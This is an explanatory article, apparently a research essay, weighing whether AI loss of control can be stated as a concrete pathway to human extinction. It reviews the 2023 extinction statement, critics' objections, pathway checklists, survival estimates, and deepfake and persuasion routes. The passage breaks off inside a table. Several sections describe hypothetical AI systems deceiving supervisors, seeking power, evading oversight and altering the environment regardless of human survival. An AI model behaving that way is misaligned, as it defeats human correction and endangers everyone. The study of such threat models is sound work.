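# Can loss of human control to AI be stated as a concrete pathway to human extinction?

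## What was claimed in 2023, and what did the critics say was missing?

The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause, or help to cause, human extinction is decades old, but it became widely debated in 2023, when many of the field's best-known scientists signed a statement that ranked the danger with nuclear war. The two main worries are that people could use AI as a weapon and that they could lose control of it, which means they could no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that shape their future. Critics replied that the signatories had named an outcome without giving a pathway to it, that is, a sequence of causes leading from a starting event to extinction, with a reason for each step.

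### The letter and the statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories included the Institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wanted a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time. It did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

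The forum post *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* contains four questions from the letter's signatories. They asked whether people should let machines flood the news and social media with falsehoods, automate every job, build artificial minds that could one day "outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of their civilisation. The last two questions come closest to extinction, but the one about losing control leaves open how people would lose it and what would happen to them afterwards.

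Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text, the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, in which it said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center said it kept the statement short because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct sentence might open up discussion and show how many of them shared the concern. But people can sign such a sentence while disagreeing entirely about how AI would cause extinction.

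The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, listed among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that many of these signatories had not signed the March letter. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised that letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed, but the statement he signed in May had hardly any nuance.

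### The eight risk categories

In a separate section of its website, the Center listed eight broad categories of risk. They match a list published a year earlier in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for AI researchers by the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, and a colleague (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). The guide described them as "speculative hazards and failure modes". The website changed three of the names, as a repost shows (Digital Rosh, *8 Examples of AI Risk*). The newer names are in brackets below.

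- Weaponization: people put AI to destructive use, for instance in automated cyberattacks or the design of chemical weapons.
- Eroded epistemics (misinformation): tailored falsehoods and highly persuasive machines weaken people's ability to reason and decide together.
- Enfeeblement: people hand so many functions to machines that know-how fades and humanity can no longer govern itself.
- Value lock-in: AI gives a small group the means to entrench its own values, for instance through surveillance and censorship.
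- Proxy misspecification (proxy gaming): a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as clicks in place of wellbeing, to a harmful extreme.
- Emergent functionality (emergent goals): a system develops abilities or aims that its designers did not foresee.
- Deception: a system misleads its supervisors because doing so helps it reach its goals.
- Power-seeking behavior: a system gathers power because power helps with almost any goal.

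In Hendrycks and Mazeika's fuller descriptions, none of the eight entries explains why no humans would survive, which a pathway to extinction would need as its last step. Enfeeblement leads to "a world that is undesirable", value lock-in to a regime that people are unlikely to overcome, and deception to systems that "irreversibly bypass human control". Even weaponization ends in harm "on a massive scale" and an "onramp to more dangerous outcomes".

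### Cristianini's argument

Nello Cristianini focused his reply on this gap. He is a professor of AI at the University of Bath who researches machine learning, computational social science and the regulation of AI (Anthony, 2024, *Meet the Academic*). His article appeared in The Conversation in the week of the statement, and Freethink republished it as *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. He wrote that he had met many of the signatories, that they were reputable scientists who meant well, and that he too favoured reducing any risk. He objected to what they had left out, for the reasons set out in steps below.

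1. Extinction is a specific event, the dying out or extermination of a species. In this case it means the loss of some eight billion people.
2. A claim that so specific an event may happen calls for a specific explanation of how.
3. Apart from weaponisation, the risks on the Center's list come with no such explanation, and the questions in the March letter do not supply one either.
4. The burden of giving the explanation lies with those who make the claim.

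The people who warn of extinction have yet to explain how it would happen, and until they do, the public has only "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing it can act on.

He added an example from politics. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, senators twice asked Altman to describe his worst case. Altman answered that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". That falls far short of human extinction, yet Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

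Cristianini left open whether AI could cause extinction. In a second comment, for the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, he said that he could "speculate and come up with some abstract scenarios", but that this was the job of those who had written the statement. In the same collection, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, went further and denied that there was any existential threat "or any evidence for one". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute and Carissa Véliz of Oxford objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms and from the companies responsible. One could accept Cristianini's argument and reject both of those claims, or the reverse. *Existential Risk?*, a letter on the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, made a request closer to Cristianini's. Its writer respected many of the signatories and called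 for a real conversation about "realistic risks".

Two specialists in the same collection unintentionally supported the charge of vagueness by interpreting the statement differently. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a roboticist at Surrey, took it to be mainly about people using AI maliciously or neglectfully, and much less a warning about AI takeover. Aitken took it to be about a machine intelligence that surpasses ours. Both readings were possible because the statement did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

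The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is right about the list, since the entries stop short of extinction, as shown above. But Cristianini covered the list unevenly. Besides weaponisation, he mentioned manipulation of the news, the inability to self-govern and oppressive regimes, and covered the rest with "and so on". The four he left unnamed were proxy gaming, emergent goals, deception and power-seeking, which bear most directly on losing control of an AI system. In his Science Media Centre comment he also described the March letter as a list of "various forms of discrimination and injustice", which leaves out its questions about minds that replace us and about loss of control. His examples were easier to dismiss, because it is much clearer that misinformation would not cause extinction than that a deceptive, power-seeking system could not, even though nobody had written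 down how such a system would do so.

Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, directly challenged the fourth premise at the time. He asked readers to imagine a large number of superintelligent aliens with access to the internet, and to consider whether they could devise a way to eliminate humans. He mentioned engineered disease as one possibility, and argued that if nobody can prove such a thing impossible, "it seems prudent to regard it as a threat to our existence". Thomas thus placed the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger, while Cristianini placed it on those who assert it.

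### Why weaponisation was the exception

Cristianini called weaponisation "a real concern, of course" but did not say why he set it apart. The most likely reason is that a weapon is a means of killing, while a censored press or a dependent population is not. But a means of killing is only part of an explanation of human extinction, because a weapon can kill millions of people and leave billions alive.

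He also found the category unclear. In the Freethink article, he wrote that the Center's main worry seemed to be the use of AI to design chemical weapons, which he noted were already banned. His point about the ban is weak, since a ban does not stop someone willing to break the law. His point about clarity is stronger. Chemical weapons are unlikely to kill a whole species spread over every continent, so he was entitled to ask whether the Center had something else in mind.

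Hendrycks and Mazeika had already included automated cyberattacks and AI control over nuclear weapons under the same heading. In the days around the statement, Hendrycks also emailed CBS MoneyWatch about "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", including AI-designed bioweapons, as Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. The phrase "societal-scale risks" covers a great deal besides extinction.

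The Center for AI Safety later filled in more of the detail. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #11* presented a new paper as the answer to a question close to Cristianini's, "why exactly is AI such a risk?" The Center's *AI Risk* page now has four categories instead of eight: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The section on malicious use features engineered pandemics prominently, which partly answers the complaint about chemical weapons. The page is less definite about competition between humans and AI systems, which it describes as leaving humanity "in a highly vulnerable position" without going as far as describing deaths.

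### Has he changed his mind?

Cristianini has since written more about machines that outdo people. In *Sfide di intelligenza artificiale*, an interview for the Italian newspaper il manifesto (Capocci, 2024), he said that we will need some more years to learn to control the technology and should be prudent in the meantime. According to *La superintelligenza artificiale* (Donghi, 2025), his 2025 book *Sovrumano* ("Superhuman") opens by asking whether a machine can be more intelligent than a human being, and Hendrycks appears in its final chapter. In *Siamo come gatti davanti al teorema di Pitagora*, an interview with the Italian news site Fanpage.it, he saw no obstacle to machines understanding problems that humans cannot even conceive of, much as a cat cannot conceive of Pythagoras' theorem. He thought that whether the result is good or bad will depend only on us.

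In these remarks, he extends his view of what machines may be able to do, but he does not describe the missing pathway or withdraw the request for one. Expecting superhuman machines is compatible with asking how everyone would die.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and the terms between them

Part of the quarrel comes from vocabulary. Six terms tend to run together in this debate, and they describe quite different situations.

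| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The death of every living human being; a catastrophe with survivors does not count | A pandemic that leaves nobody alive anywhere |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects | A worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow |
| Loss of control | People can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that shape their future | Engineers cannot shut down or retrain the systems that run a country's banks and power stations |
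| Disempowerment | People survive but no longer have real influence over how the world is run | AI systems run firms, courts and ministries while people live on what the systems allot them |
| Takeover | AI systems gain decisive power over the world against the will of humans | AI systems seize military and communications networks and defeat every attempt to retake them |
| Risk factor | Something that makes a catastrophe likelier or harder to survive but could not cause it alone | False rumours about vaccines keep a government from containing an epidemic |

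Humans could lose control to AI without a takeover. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe organisations that "voluntarily cede control to AI systems in order to keep up" with a faster world. A takeover would not necessarily kill anyone either, since the new rulers might keep people alive. Risk factors are distinct from both. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, groups the erosion of shared truth by misinformation under "decay", meaning scenarios in which AI makes civilisation more fragile and so potentially opens the way to extinction. On that account, misinformation could contribute to extinction, but something else would have to cause the deaths.

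The confusion comes from "existential risk", the widest of these terms, which Hendrycks and Mazeika define as a risk that can "permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential". By that definition, the unbreakable tyranny in the table counts as an existential risk even if its subjects live long lives and have children. Cristianini took his definition of extinction from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and looked for something on the list that would end the species. So the Center could be right that oppressive regimes are an existential risk even if Cristianini is right that they are not a route to extinction.

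This does not fully answer his complaint, though, because the signatories chose the word "extinction". Hendrycks seems to have seen the difference. In the Center for AI Safety press release, he counted misinformation and disempowerment among "immediate AI risks" and separately mentioned the risk that future AIs "could pose a threat to human existence". This nearly concedes Cristianini's point about those two categories, but it doesn't explain how AI would threaten human existence. A later survey, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), also separates these harms. It lists epistemic erosion, power concentration, value lock-in and enfeeblement as "accumulative" systemic risks and covers misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, in a different section.

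Experts still disagree. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* put that question to five of them, and three said no. Its introduction noted that there was no consensus on "if and how" extinction might happen. The question was in the news again in September 2026 after Anthropic researchers issued public warnings. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cautioned readers that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

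## What would a specific pathway to extinction have to explain?

Cristianini asked for a specific explanation of how AI would end the species, but he did not say how specific it had to be. Researchers who study asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Even very large disasters usually leave survivors, so anyone who names one as a possible cause of extinction has to explain why nobody would survive it. Together, three works on this problem give a list of questions that apply to any proposed pathway, whether it begins with an asteroid or AI.

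### From catastrophe to extinction

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a global catastrophe into three parts: a threat damages a "critical system", the damage spreads around the world, and people fail to prevent or limit it. A critical system is anything people depend on to survive in their present form, from the organs of the body to the food supply. The researchers hoped to show what different dangers have in common. For example, an asteroid strike, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so other ways of producing food might help in each case. But the classification covers disasters that could kill a large share of humanity, so a disaster can have all three parts and still leave billions of survivors.

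*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) described three layers of defence, all of which a disaster must get through to cause extinction. People can prevent a disaster from starting, respond to it before it becomes global and, if both of those fail, live through it. The paper called the third layer resilience. People are resilient in this sense because they live all over the planet, some go for months without contact with anyone else, and some have several years' worth of food in store.

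*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an October preprint, applies the same kind of reasoning to AI. Its "pathway-and-barrier approach" is to list the steps between an initial failure and extinction, name the barriers that might stop each step, and explain why those barriers would fail. Barriers include safety testing, limits on what an AI system can reach, regulation, emergency shutdowns and people's capacity to survive. Every step needs its own evidence, because showing that a failure could spread does not show that it would kill everyone.

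The preprint is conceptual, with more than a hundred numbered formulas that only label relationships. The two researchers did not measure any of the quantities in them or estimate a probability of extinction. Their work is a useful guide to what someone would have to show, but it adds no evidence that AI could cause extinction.

### The checklist

Between them, the three works support seven questions.

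1. What starts the process? Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort origins by how many people take part and whether they foresee or intend the harm. A small group may cause a disaster by accident, on purpose, or with a new technology whose danger nobody has noticed. A large population may cause one because the damage is slow to appear, as it was with asbestos, because nobody will stop unless everyone else does, or because they are at war. With AI, the starting point could be a system with the wrong aims, a malicious user or a race between companies, and each calls for different precautions.

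2. By what means do people die? Some threats attack the body directly, and others take away food, water or a habitable climate. "People lose control of AI" is not an answer, since losing control of something does not kill anyone by itself.

3. How does it reach everyone? Cotton-Barratt and colleagues found three ways in which something could kill everyone directly. It could be present everywhere that people might live, like a poison throughout the atmosphere. People could carry it with them, like an infectious disease. Or an intelligent agent, human or machine, could deliberately seek people out. They dismissed the idea that a disaster might reach every last person by chance.

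4. Why do people fail to stop it? Some disasters are global from the first moment. Others grow suddenly because they pass through a system that concentrates power, such as the chain of command over nuclear weapons. A disaster that grows in many smaller steps gives people many chances to react, so an account of it has to explain why they missed them all. It may have moved too fast, stayed hidden for too long, or destroyed the trust and communications that people needed to act together.

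5. Why does no group survive and recover? The answer has to cover submarine crews, isolated peoples and people in shelters. If some of them live through the initial disaster, it also has to explain why their descendants die out.

6. Over what period? Cotton-Barratt and colleagues calculate the probability of extinction by a stated date, such as 2100. The date matters because the loss of some vital social ability might take hundreds or thousands of years to end in extinction, and a warning about this century is a much stronger claim than a warning about the next thousand years.

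7. What could be observed along the way? If a pathway has several steps, people should be able to see some of the early ones before the late ones happen. Without anything to look for, nobody could check the account or know when to act on it.

Many people would answer the question about failing to stop the process by mentioning the off switch. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching a system off is often a practical safeguard. It works if people notice the danger in time, know which machines are responsible and can manage without them. It may not work if copies are running in several countries, if hospitals and power grids depend on the system, or if people and other programs have already acted on its output. Anyone proposing a pathway therefore has to explain which of these conditions fails and why.

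The table applies the checklist to an asteroid strike and an AI agent. The asteroid strike appears in both of the older works. The AI agent is a short example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, based on earlier warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others.

| Question | Large asteroid | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | A very large asteroid hits the Earth | An AI system improves itself far faster than anyone foresaw |
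| By what means do people die? | Dust blocks the sun, crops fail and people starve | Not stated |
| How does it reach everyone? | Dust spreads through the atmosphere | The system deliberately tries to kill everyone |
| Why do people fail to stop it? | Nobody can deflect the asteroid, and the damage is global at once | Its abilities grow too quickly for people to respond |
| Why does no group survive and recover? | The darkness outlasts all food stores, and nobody finds another way to eat | It wants nobody left who could interfere with its aims; how it finds them all is not stated |
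| Over what period? | Several years | Possibly this century; how long the killing takes is not stated |
| What could be observed? | Astronomers can spot the asteroid in advance | Not stated |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues were able to classify the origin, growth and final stage of the AI agent example without deciding how the system would kill people. They wrote a few sentences about the agent to illustrate their classification, and they called the example speculative, so it would be unfair to treat it as their best attempt at a pathway.

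### The chain of probabilities

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also turned the three layers of defence into a formula. For one danger over one period, it reads:

P(extinction) = P(start) × P(global spread, given start) × P(no survivors, given spread)

P(start) is the chance that prevention fails and the danger causes a catastrophe. The next factor is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and the last is the chance that a global catastrophe leaves nobody alive or able to recover.

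Suppose, using invented figures, that AI has a 0.1 chance of causing a catastrophe this century, that such a catastrophe has a 0.1 chance of becoming global, and that a global one has a 0.01 chance of ending in extinction. The chance of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Someone who accepts the first two figures but puts the third at 0.5 would get 0.005, or 1 in 200. The two estimates of extinction differ by a factor of 50, even though both use the same chance of a global catastrophe.

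The product can't be larger than its smallest factor. So anyone who puts the risk of extinction from one such danger at 1 in 10 must think that a global catastrophe of that kind would have at least a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone. If all three factors were equal, each would have to be about 0.46 to give that 1 in 10. High estimates of extinction risk therefore depend on assumptions about whether anyone would survive, even when the people who make them don't discuss survival.

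Each factor in the formula assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so one cannot take the chance of no survivors from some other kind of disaster. An AI system that had overcome every human attempt to stop it would threaten the remaining people in a very different way from a cloud of dust. Sienicki and Sienicki add that several barriers can fail together if they depend on the same power supply, communications or institutions. Treating such barriers as independent understates the danger.

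The formula covers only one danger at a time, so a total would have to include many routes. It also assumes that extinction follows a global catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki keep a separate term for permanent losses that happen without one, such as a gradual loss of human influence. If such a loss eventually led to extinction, the formula's three factors would not account for it.

### Why it is hard to leave no survivors

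A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would be far worse than anything in recorded history, but it would leave about 830,000 people alive. Whether humanity went extinct would depend on what happened to them.

In research funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether the survivors of such a collapse would die out within about a generation. She assumed a world population of 8 billion, considered three cases of increasing severity, and estimated the point at which extinction would become more likely than survival.

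| Share killed | Survivors | Further damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |
| Between 99.999% and 99.9999% | Between 80,000 and 8,000 | Not included | Becomes more likely than not somewhere in this range |

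She reasons that survivors could live for a time on food and goods the dead left behind, which in her mildest case might last between a year and a decade. During that time, they could learn to farm, fish or hunt. Many would already know how to farm, as she estimated that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. A disaster would also affect some regions less than others. Even a nuclear winter that ended farming across the Northern Hemisphere might leave parts of the Southern Hemisphere usable.

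Some of her evidence supports the opposite conclusion. The Franklin expedition's more than 100 well-equipped explorers became stranded in the Arctic and slowly died because they did not know how to hunt there, although the Inuit had lived in the region for millennia. Similar ignorance killed explorers in Australia and Florida, where food was much easier to find. People from industrial societies could die in the same way, but the Inuit example also shows that other groups can live well where newcomers die.

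Rodriguez estimated that repopulating the Earth without a dangerous loss of genetic diversity would take at least 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group would not necessarily die out. She noted that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived between 600 and 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly.

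She also calculated how pessimistic one would have to be to expect extinction. If 8 million survivors live in separate groups, and each group has an independent 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of groups.

- With 800 groups of 10,000 people, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000.
- With 80 groups of 100,000, it is 45%.
- With 8 groups of a million, it is 92%, but one would have to believe that a million people in one place are almost certain to die out.

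The result depends on each group surviving or dying out independently, as Rodriguez acknowledged. A drought or an outbreak of disease in one valley does little harm to people on another continent. But if a single cause decided the fate of every group, the chance of extinction would be 99% however many groups there were.

Rodriguez studied disasters whose survivors have to cope with the conditions left behind but aren't pursued. An AI system that kept looking for survivors would threaten all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues noted that a deliberate killer could anticipate people's plans for survival and respond to them. So the large numbers of survivors in Rodriguez's cases are good evidence against extinction by war, famine or the failure of computer networks, but much weaker evidence against extinction by a capable agent trying to kill everyone. Anyone who proposes a pathway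 that relies on such an agent still has to explain why it would try and how it could succeed.

Her work is also less certain than its figures might suggest. She called it a first step and said she was more confident in some parts than others. In the most severe of her three cases, she was unsure how many further shocks the survivors would face and whether groups would avoid one another for fear of disease. She also left out a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation before extinction. Either could make extinction more likely, but would also add steps to any pathway that relied on it.

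An extinction pathway would also have to explain how people in the safest places die. *No Place to Hide?* compared how well different places could withstand nuclear war, asteroids, large eruptions, cyberattacks, pandemics and other dangers, and found none that was resilient against all of them. Australia did well against the widest range, though people there would still need trade and cooperation. The features that helped most often were isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and systems without a single point of failure. Some of these conflict, since an isolated country may be safer from disease but find it harder to get spare parts. A pathway that combines several dangers may be more likely to kill even the best-placed people.

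### Which dangers could meet the standard?

In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviewed the research on what could kill everyone and how likely it is, and concluded that natural events are extremely unlikely to do so. One study he cites estimated, from how long humans and their relatives have survived, that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year, although modern societies may be fragile in ways that earlier people were not. Some scholars think that human populations would survive somewhere even if the Earth were hit by an asteroid about the size of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

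He reached similar conclusions about several dangers that people create or worsen. A nuclear war could kill billions but appears unlikely to cause extinction directly. Studies by Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers, also found that the direct risk from climate change appears very low, although other researchers say its worst outcomes need more study. Experts differ considerably on engineered diseases. One pair considered extinction from them extremely unlikely but possible, while Ord put the chance at 1 in 30 over the next century.

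ÓhÉigeartaigh, a specialist in extinction risk, said he knew of no credible work presenting a plausible pathway by which natural pandemics could lead to extinction, and he counted this against them as a primary cause of it. Cristianini asked for much the same kind of pathway for AI. He was not holding AI to a special standard, since ÓhÉigeartaigh applied a similar one to a danger that has killed many millions of people.

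ÓhÉigeartaigh considered loss of control the AI danger in the review most directly linked to extinction. He described a future system with superhuman abilities to reason and plan, whose aims do not fully match ours. It might get round human oversight that stood in its way, then alter the Earth's environment on a large scale without regard for whether people survived. This is a fuller answer than the example of the AI agent, because making the whole planet uninhabitable would also kill isolated groups without the system having to find them. But ÓhÉigeartaigh did not explain how the system would acquire the industrial power to do this, why nobody would stop it partway through, or how long it would take.

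He also considered combinations of threats. For instance, a world recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. Combinations are therefore more plausible than most single causes, but he still called total extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats together.

The review also contains probability estimates for AI. Ord put the risk from AI systems with the wrong aims at 1 in 10 over the next century. ÓhÉigeartaigh reported this as a chance of extinction, although Ord's overall total of 1 in 6 is for existential catastrophe of any kind. Of 2,778 AI researchers surveyed, between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome". These figures show that many informed people are worried, but they do not provide a pathway. ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that such estimates rest largely on subjective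 judgement, because nothing similar has happened before. They also do not separate the chance of a global catastrophe from the chance that it leaves no survivors.

### How much detail is enough?

People can describe a danger in four grades of detail. Nuclear war makes a good example because scientists have studied its effects for decades.

| Grade | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category | A general heading for a kind of harm | Nuclear war |
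| Mechanism | The causes that lead from start to outcome, with a reason for each step | Smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail for years and people starve |
| Scenario | One particular story in which the mechanism operates | After a false alarm on a winter night, one government launches its missiles and another replies |
| Instructions | Enough practical detail for someone to cause the harm | How to obtain or launch the weapons |

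Critics want more than a category of risk. Most entries on the Center for AI Safety's list named only a category, without any steps that a reader could dispute.

A proposed mechanism can be tested. ÓhÉigeartaigh described a dispute between two teams that modelled the climate after a nuclear war. One estimated that over 5 billion people could die following a war between Russia and the United States. The other modelled the soot from nuclear explosions and predicted less soot in the atmosphere and a less severe outcome. The teams could debate this productively without knowing who would start the war or when. Knowing the mechanism also helps governments prepare, for example by storing food.

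A scenario makes the steps easier to imagine, and writing one can reveal gaps that are easy to miss in a general description. But its extra details make it less likely. If a mechanism has a 1 in 100 chance of operating, and a scenario adds three details that each have an even chance of being right, the scenario has a 1 in 800 chance. Showing that the scenario is improbable would therefore be weak evidence against the mechanism. Sienicki and Sienicki accept scenarios as a way to explore a danger if the assumptions are clear, but warn that scenarios can contain more detail than the evidence supports.

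A specific pathway should not have to include instructions for carrying it out. Instructions would help an attacker and aren't needed to judge the danger, since people can understand how a nuclear winter would cause famine without knowing how to build a bomb. Sienicki and Sienicki left out operational methods for the same reason.

Meeting the critics' demand therefore requires a mechanism, from which people could identify steps to watch for or block. Cristianini gave no sign that by "specific" he meant a full scenario with dates and named actors, and those details would not have helped him understand why everyone would die.

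The mechanism does have to extend all the way to extinction, however. Some accounts might describe in detail how an AI system escapes control and then just add that it kills everyone. They stop being specific where the claim of extinction needs the most support. Saying that a superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, would find some way to do it has the same weakness. That may be a good reason to worry, but it does not explain what would happen to the people on a remote island.

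## Could manipulated news or an oppressive regime end the human species?

We can fairly test Cristianini's claim about manipulated news and oppressive regimes by tracing the strongest chain of causes from each danger and seeing where it stops. Manipulated news could lead towards mass death in at least three ways: a false report could start a nuclear war, distrust could stop people from protecting themselves in a pandemic, or persuasive machines could talk people into handing over power.

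### A forged message in a nuclear crisis

The nuclear route has six steps.

1. Two nuclear-armed states are close to war.
2. A forged recording, video or satellite image convinces one side's leader that an attack has begun.
3. The leader has only minutes to decide and orders a launch.
4. The other side launches its own weapons.
5. Cities burn, smoke blocks the sun and harvests fail, so that people starve even in countries that took no part in the war.
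6. Nobody anywhere survives.

Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford, described the early steps in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He imagined three crises. According to Salisbury CND's reposted newsletter, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 23rd 2026*, one is over Taiwan, one is between the United States and North Korea, and one is in Europe and begins with a NATO exercise. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, quotes Lin's warning that AI could raise the danger by "amplifying disinformation, overloading analysts, compressing decision timelines". More recently, Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argued that current AI systems could already have these effects.

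Forgeries have already appeared in a real crisis. After India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase on 10 May 2025, people shared AI-made satellite images, fake videos of explosions and an audio clip in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert, according to the Modern Diplomacy commentary *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025). Neither country used a nuclear weapon, and a clip spreading online does not show that any leader believed it. Forgers also approach officials directly. Someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, to try to get information from his counterparts, according to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

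One experiment comes closer to testing whether a forgery can change a military decision. In late 2025, NATO worked with Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting deepfakes (realistic AI-made forgeries of people or events). The company put a forged news video into a war game in which experienced planners also had accurate reports. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*, the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports and ordered military action in the fictional region of Valkenvania. The account comes from the company, which has an interest in the result, and omits the number of planners. The exercise did not involve nuclear weapons.

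A leader in a nuclear crisis would have very little time to find out the truth. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response, and that newer missiles could reduce this to less than ten. It contrasts this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian summary of a Foreign Affairs article, adds that the law does not require a US president to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike.

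The AI Frontiers commentary also argues that governments are very unlikely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, because political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep that decision in human hands. But a human can still make it on false information. The commentary reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-made images and shared them online. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer Stanislav Petrov prevented a disaster by correctly judging that it was a false alarm. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could make such doubt rarer by giving leaders false confidence in what they see.

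A leader might also spread the false report himself. Drollette cites Polina Sinovets, who argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in October 2022 to claim that Ukraine would set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. She thinks he wanted to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, and that the campaign risked a war between Russia and NATO.

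The early steps are therefore plausible, although none of these cases shows a leader coming close to launching because of a forgery. The last step, from war to extinction, is much weaker. ÓhÉigeartaigh considered direct extinction unlikely, and starting a war with a forgery would hardly change how many people survive it. Survival would depend on factors such as the amount of smoke, the size of food stores and the distance from the fighting.

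### Refusing to respond to a pandemic

In the pandemic route, a dangerous disease appears, and false claims convince many people that it is a hoax or that the vaccine is worse than the illness. They refuse to isolate or get vaccinated, the outbreak becomes global, and the disease kills everyone.

AI could encourage such a refusal by producing convincing falsehoods or by making people doubt things that are true. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper about Sudan, describes how people who know that forgeries exist can dismiss unwelcome facts as fake. Researchers call the advantage this gives to dishonest people the "liar's dividend". People could dismiss a genuine warning about a disease in the same way. However, there is little direct evidence that AI can make people ignore health advice, and people in power can spread health misinformation without AI. Drollette quotes Lisa Fazio,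 who accuses those who run the US health department of doing so.

Even if AI could persuade people on a huge scale, it is hard to see how lies about surviving a disease would lead to human extinction. If following the health advice keeps people alive, the lies would have to convince everyone on Earth to ignore it. If the advice does not help, the disease kills people whether or not they believe the lies.

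The chain from manipulated news to extinction is strongest when quick action in one place would have protected the whole world. If manipulated news led a city to ignore an order to isolate, a disease that would otherwise have died out there could escape. The news would then explain why people failed to stop the outbreak, but not why the disease killed everyone, including people on remote islands who never saw the news. That would depend on the disease itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh found the same gap in the case for extinction from natural pandemics.

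### Talking people into giving up power

Persuasion is the route most relevant to loss of control. AI systems, or the people who own them, might persuade voters, officials and managers to give the systems more authority and remove the checks on them, until nobody could take that authority back. For humans to go extinct, whoever then held power would still have to kill everyone or let them die.

Good evidence now shows that AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute. In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI system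 that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, so the researchers could separate the effect of persuasion from other changes.

AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, and no group of humans matched it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
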